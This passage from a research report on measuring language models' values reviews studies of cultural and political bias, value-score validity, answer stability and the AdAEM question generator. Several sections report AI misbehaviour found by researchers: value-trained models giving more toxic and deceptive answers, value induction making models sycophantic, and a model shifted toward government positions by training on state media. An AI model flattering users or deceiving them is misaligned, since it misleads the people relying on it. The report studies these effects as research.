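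With all the relevant statements included, the national pattern is much weaker. On acceptance of unequal power, scored from −2 to 2, the Chinese models Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 scored −0.04 and −0.43, and the American models GPT-4.1 and Llama 3 scored −0.10 and −0.52, each in its home language. Each Chinese model scored closer to an American model than to the other Chinese model. These results, from only two models per country, are weak evidence that models take on the culture of the country where they were made.

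*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) scored 840 responses in which three leading models gave advice on personal dilemmas across ten countries, and compared them with local survey answers. The advice was more individualist than the survey answers by 0.76 points on average, and by 1.85 in Nigeria. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist. The individualist lean was stronger in dilemmas about marriage and gender roles but reversed in those about authority at work, so a single label such as "Western" would be too simple.

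A model's political lean can differ from its cultural values. Ozerov (2026), in *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, asked models hundreds of politically sensitive questions about China and measured how far their open-ended answers agreed with official positions or favoured the government. DeepSeek-R1 ranked highest for pro-China lean, although the platform found it no closer than other models to Chinese values. A model can, for example, share American attitudes to divorce and still repeat Beijing's position on Taiwan.

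Ozerov also found that Chinese models gave more pro-China answers in Chinese than in English, and that forcing yes-or-no answers sometimes changed the results substantially. A score for political lean therefore depends on the language and the answer format. We also can't average these studies into one measure of how Western a model is because, as Didenko and colleagues point out, scores on Schwartz's values, Hofstede's dimensions and the main World Values Survey axes have no common scale.

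Some direct evidence shows that training text can shift a model's political answers. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues continued training Llama-2-13B on Chinese state-coordinated media. After as few as 6,400 documents, the model gave a more pro-government answer than the original nearly 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. This makes the platform team's explanation based on training data more plausible, but the experiment measured favourability towards a government, not Schwartz's values. To find out whether Western text produces the Western value profiles, researchers would need to vary the training text in the same way and measure those values.

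## Whether the scores predict behaviour, and how the platform has been maintained

A value profile is most useful if it helps to predict what a model will do outside the test. In his April 2025 talk, Yi described values as a latent variable, something researchers can't observe directly but that shapes what they can observe. He said that if researchers could decipher it, they could tell whether a model is safe and even predict whether it will do something bad later. He also said there was a "clear correlation" between models' values and their reported risks.

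His example was the question about teaching methods. o3-mini's answer was that experiential learning builds skills such as creativity, while DeepSeek-R1's was that exams are still traditional. Yao and colleagues write in the platform paper that such cases "validate the accuracy" of the scores. Value Compass gives the same example in its findings report, but then says that the correlations so far "remain weak".

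The cautious version of the claim is easier to defend. Yao and colleagues link DeepSeek-R1's answer to Conformity, but its warning that students who don't memorise enough will do badly in exams could just as well express Achievement. Someone who already knows the scores can therefore match the answer to either value.

In the findings report's one other example, o3-mini scored poorly on both Fairness and avoiding toxic or unfair content. But models in general did badly on that kind of content, and several companies' models were weak on Fairness, so the match may have little to do with o3-mini in particular.

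A better test would compare the scores of all 33 models with behaviour that someone else had measured. Even then, ten values and six domains of harm give 60 correlations, and about three would look statistically significant by chance.

### Training values into a model

Choi and Lee, working with Yi, Yao and others, took a more direct approach by changing a model's values and observing what else changed. For *Unintended Harms of Value-Aligned LLMs* (2025), they trained 154 versions of Llama-2-7B, each on a different profile of Schwartz's values. Fourteen profiles were extreme, giving top importance to one value or one group of values and minimum importance to the rest. The other 140 came from the European Social Survey respondents whose answers were closest to those extremes.

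On 3,000 prompts that tend to draw out toxic text, the 154 value-trained models had an average toxicity rate of 30.9%, compared with 17.0% for the original model. Training on general instructions instead brought the rate down to 5 or 6%. The value-training examples don't obviously explain the increase, since only five of more than 8,000 had a toxicity score above 50%. Other kinds of training can also do harm. On a separate bias test, a model trained only to summarise dialogues produced negative text about demographic groups more often than the value-trained models did.

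Choi and colleagues then checked which values went with which kinds of harmful answer. These were some of the clearest links:

| Value | More harm | Less harm |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Sexual content, physical harm, political campaigning | |
| Power | Hate speech, discrimination | Deception, physical violence, privacy violations |
| Achievement | | Hate speech, sexual content |
| Universalism | Deception, political campaigning | |
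| Self-Direction | Adult content | |

This supports Yi's claim that values carry information about risk, though the associations are not what most people would guess. Universalism, or concern for everyone's welfare, was associated with more deception, and Power with less. Choi and colleagues suggest that the Power result arose because the training arguments labelled with Power were often about the need to prevent violence. If so, the models may have learned the content of particular arguments rather than the value itself.

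Choi and colleagues also told models to disregard the value linked to a given harm. For deception, telling the value-trained models to disregard Universalism cut the average harmfulness of their answers from 3.43 to 2.69 on a five-point scale, while a plain safety instruction cut it only to 2.91. The effect was smaller in newer models without value training. Qwen-2.5-7B's average fell from 4.58 to 4.30 with the value instruction and to 3.92 with the safety instruction. They did not compare this with an instruction to disregard an unrelated value, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from disregarding Universalism in particular.

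The study doesn't use the platform's scores. To check that the training worked, it also gives the models a questionnaire, a kind of test the platform's team distrusts.

*How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior* (2026) reports a more encouraging result from training models in 15 values, that training in positive values made them safer. But training in one value also brought out related values and sometimes contrary ones, and training in any of the values made the models more validating and sycophantic. A developer who trained a model to score higher on Benevolence might therefore also make it more flattering, and the Benevolence score wouldn't show this.

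### Whether the labels match the people who hold the values

Any link between values and behaviour also depends on identifying the values correctly. To do this, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Value Portrait*, collected 104 real questions from chatbot users and advice seekers, and GPT-4o wrote five answers to each. They asked 681 people to rate how similar the answers were to their own thoughts, and measured the same people's values with a Schwartz questionnaire. About 46 people rated each answer. An answer counts as a test of Security, for example, if people who care more about security tend to find it more like their own thinking.

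Older datasets did badly by this standard. In a sample from FULCRA, an earlier dataset by Yao, Yi and others, only 10% of items matched their labels. This is a reason to doubt any method that infers values from text, including the platform's.

The 10% figure probably makes the labels look worse than they are, though. "Every child deserves clean water" plainly expresses Universalism, but if almost everyone agrees with it, people's ratings won't depend on how much they care about Universalism, and the item will fail.

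A fair number of Han and colleagues' own items may be flukes. With 520 answers and ten values, there are 5,200 correlations to check, and 549 passed the threshold. Roughly 200 would pass by chance if there were no real correlations.

When 44 models rated the same answers, they ranked Benevolence, Security and Self-Direction high and Tradition, Power and Achievement low. The platform's order is similar, except that Tradition and Achievement are in the middle. This modestly supports the platform's broad ordering, given how different the methods are.

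### How stable the answers are

Scores can't predict much if a model's answers change from one attempt to the next. Microsoft lists whether models have stable value structures as one of the questions the wider project is investigating.

Du, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models*, asked four small models each question ten times. On a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire, GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every item, while Mistral-7B never did. When the models wrote freely, Mistral-7B kept the same stance on only 10% of the items. Across all four models and two sets of questions, the share of items with a consistent stance ranged from 10% to 58%.

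One stray answer in ten is enough to count as inconsistent here, so the 10% result is less damaging to a platform that relies on free answers than it looks. A model that takes the same stance 95% of the time would keep it through ten attempts on only 60% of questions, and the 10% result is about what we'd expect from a model that does so 79% of the time. The platform averages over many questions, which removes much of this noise, but the average can't predict how the model will answer one particular user.

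Persuasion had a larger effect. Llama-3-8B changed its choice in 91.9% of the decision scenarios after one round of persuasion by another copy of itself. Du and colleagues tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so larger models may change their choices less often.

Newer and larger models also change their priorities with the situation. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. It compared their answers to a Schwartz questionnaire with their answers to 1,440 questions that set two values against each other. For example, a question about a plan for mass surveillance to prevent terrorism sets Security against Self-Direction. Some of the questions also gave the model a role or put it under pressure.

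In concrete conflicts, Tradition and Benevolence rose relative to the other values in all ten models, while Conformity fell in nine and Universalism in eight. The changes averaged between half a point and one point on a six-point scale. This supports the platform's case against questionnaires, because the models' abstract answers were a poor guide to their concrete ones.

But Zhang and colleagues found that the concrete answers were easy to change. They asked each model to argue for one side, argue for the other, or answer neutrally, and the scores came out in the expected order for 93 of 100 combinations of model and value. Power rose from ninth place to first in GPT-5.2 and from tenth to first in Qwen3-Max when the models were told to follow one supreme principle. When the question required an immediate, high-stakes choice, Security rose and Hedonism fell in all ten models.

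Some of this flexibility is just obedience, much as a lawyer can have values and still argue either side of a case. Still, companies routinely give their chatbots roles and instructions, so a profile from neutral questions may not describe the product that people use. The flexibility also had limits. Even when a question invited criticism of Self-Direction or Universalism, none of the ten models was negative about them on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a single profile is at best a partial summary. They rely on GPT-4o as the judge, but its scores agreed with human ratings about as well as the human raters agreed with each other.

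### Whether a ranking predicts choices

The most direct test of prediction comes from an interim note on the Alignment Forum by a researcher who signs as Tim. He used a public dataset of 43,960 chat questions, each of which lets a model express two different values, and ranked 3,302 values for each model. The ranking gives each value a strength $\theta$, and the chance that value A wins out over value B is

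$$P(A \text{ over } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}$$

The full version also adjusts for questions whose wording favours one side. In GPT-4.1-mini, "dramatic craft" has a strength of 1.71 and "narrative restraint" has a strength of −0.02, so dramatic craft should win about 85% of the time on a neutral question. In Grok-4 the gap between them is 7.10, so dramatic craft should almost always win.

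Tim fitted the rankings on 90% of the questions and used them to predict the answers to the other 10%, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The predictions were right 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 and 85.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 63.9% for GPT-4o and 62.4% for o4-mini. The rankings therefore predict some models' choices well and others' only a little better than chance. The platform reports scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o side by side, and if this result carries over to those scores, they may predict Claude's behaviour much better than GPT-4o's.

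The rankings also partly predicted behaviour in longer conversations. Tim tested 20 pairs of values on four models with Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic, and the rankings did better than chance within each model. They predicted differences between models, which a leaderboard is meant to show, only for some pairs of models.

He also tried to use the rankings to predict refusals. Rewording borderline requests to appeal to a model's top-ranked values generally did not change whether it refused. Tim suggests that safety training may instil something like hard rules that override other values. The experiment was small, but it bears on what Yi hoped to predict. If refusals follow rules, a value profile may not predict the behaviour that matters most for safety.

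### AdAEM, the later question generator

Yao and colleagues credited the platform's question generator to GETA in their June 2025 preprint and to AdAEM in the published version. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2025) first described AdAEM in May 2025, and Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026) presented a later version as a talk at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

AdAEM looks for controversial questions, on the theory that these bring out differences in values. It starts from general topics such as overwork or renewable energy, then repeats four steps:

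1. It picks a topic that has produced revealing questions so far or that it has rarely tried.
2. Language models write new questions on that topic.
3. Cheaper models help refine each question. The algorithm keeps answers that express a model's values clearly and differ from other models' answers, then rewrites the question to make such differences more likely.
4. Stronger models answer the refined question, and the algorithm uses the result to update the topic's average.

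For the first step, AdAEM picks the topic with the highest value of

$$Q_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln B}{C_i}}$$

where $Q_i$ is the topic's average score, $C_i$ is how often AdAEM has tried it and $B$ is the total number of tries allowed. Suppose $B$ is 100. A topic with an average of 1.0 after 25 tries gets 1.61, while one with an average of 0.5 after four tries gets 2.02. AdAEM picks the second topic, because four tries are too few to write it off.

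Like the platform's formula, AdAEM's objective rewards differences between models. It also rewards answers whose values differ from those in the question, to guard against models repeating the values in a leading question. This safeguard is only partial, because a model that always argued against the question's slant would score well on this measure even though the question would still be shaping its answers.

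Duan and colleagues score models differently from the platform, which uses an average. They extract the reasons from each answer and record every value that at least one reason expresses, whichever side the model takes. They then compare the models with TrueSkill, a system for rating players from their game results, and report how often each model wins against the others. This avoids relying on a classifier's absolute scores, which may be biased or bunch together at the top. But a model that gives more reasons has more chances to express a value, and a model's win rate can drop when another model is added, even if its own answers stay the same.

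The first version of AdAEM produced 12,310 questions and scored 16 models. The method can work with other value systems, but these questions cover only Schwartz's ten values. Their wording is less repetitive than that of standard questionnaires, but they are closer to each other in meaning than the questions in ValueDCG, an earlier and smaller set (0.44 against 0.36 on a similarity measure).

Duan and colleagues report that their questions reveal differences between models better than earlier tests do. That doesn't show whether the scores predict anything else, and the same is true of the platform's own evolving questions.

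### Updates, licence and releases

The platform can evolve as promised only if someone reruns it. Yao and colleagues describe it as continuously updated, and they plan to publish old rounds of questions, which would also give outsiders a record of the updates.

The platform's public documents show little sign of those rounds. A March 2026 copy of Value Compass's findings report gives no evaluation date, and the newest models it names, such as o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Pro, date from early 2025. The report includes none of the ten models that Zhang and colleagues tested in 2026. A February 2026 copy of the project page has only the abstract, with no list of models or log of updates.

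This doesn't prove that updates stopped, because the interactive leaderboard could have newer scores than the documents around it. Microsoft's page for the wider project doesn't mention an update either, but in August 2026 its list of representative publications still ended with 2025 and left out the ICLR version of AdAEM, so it could easily have left out a new round of testing too.

A long gap would be hard to make up, because the team can retest old models on new questions only while companies still offer those models.

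Yao and colleagues also planned to add more interactive features, an analysis of how well models fit an individual user's values, and more cultures as survey data become available. They acknowledge that good data are scarcest for underrepresented cultures, which the platform currently leaves out.

The platform has a CC BY-NC-SA licence. Others may share and adapt the material if they give credit, don't use it commercially and release their own versions on the same terms. The team has released AdAEM's code and questions on the project's GitHub page, so outsiders can write questions for newer models. To add those models to the platform's rankings, they would also need its value recognizer and the exact questions that the original 33 models answered.
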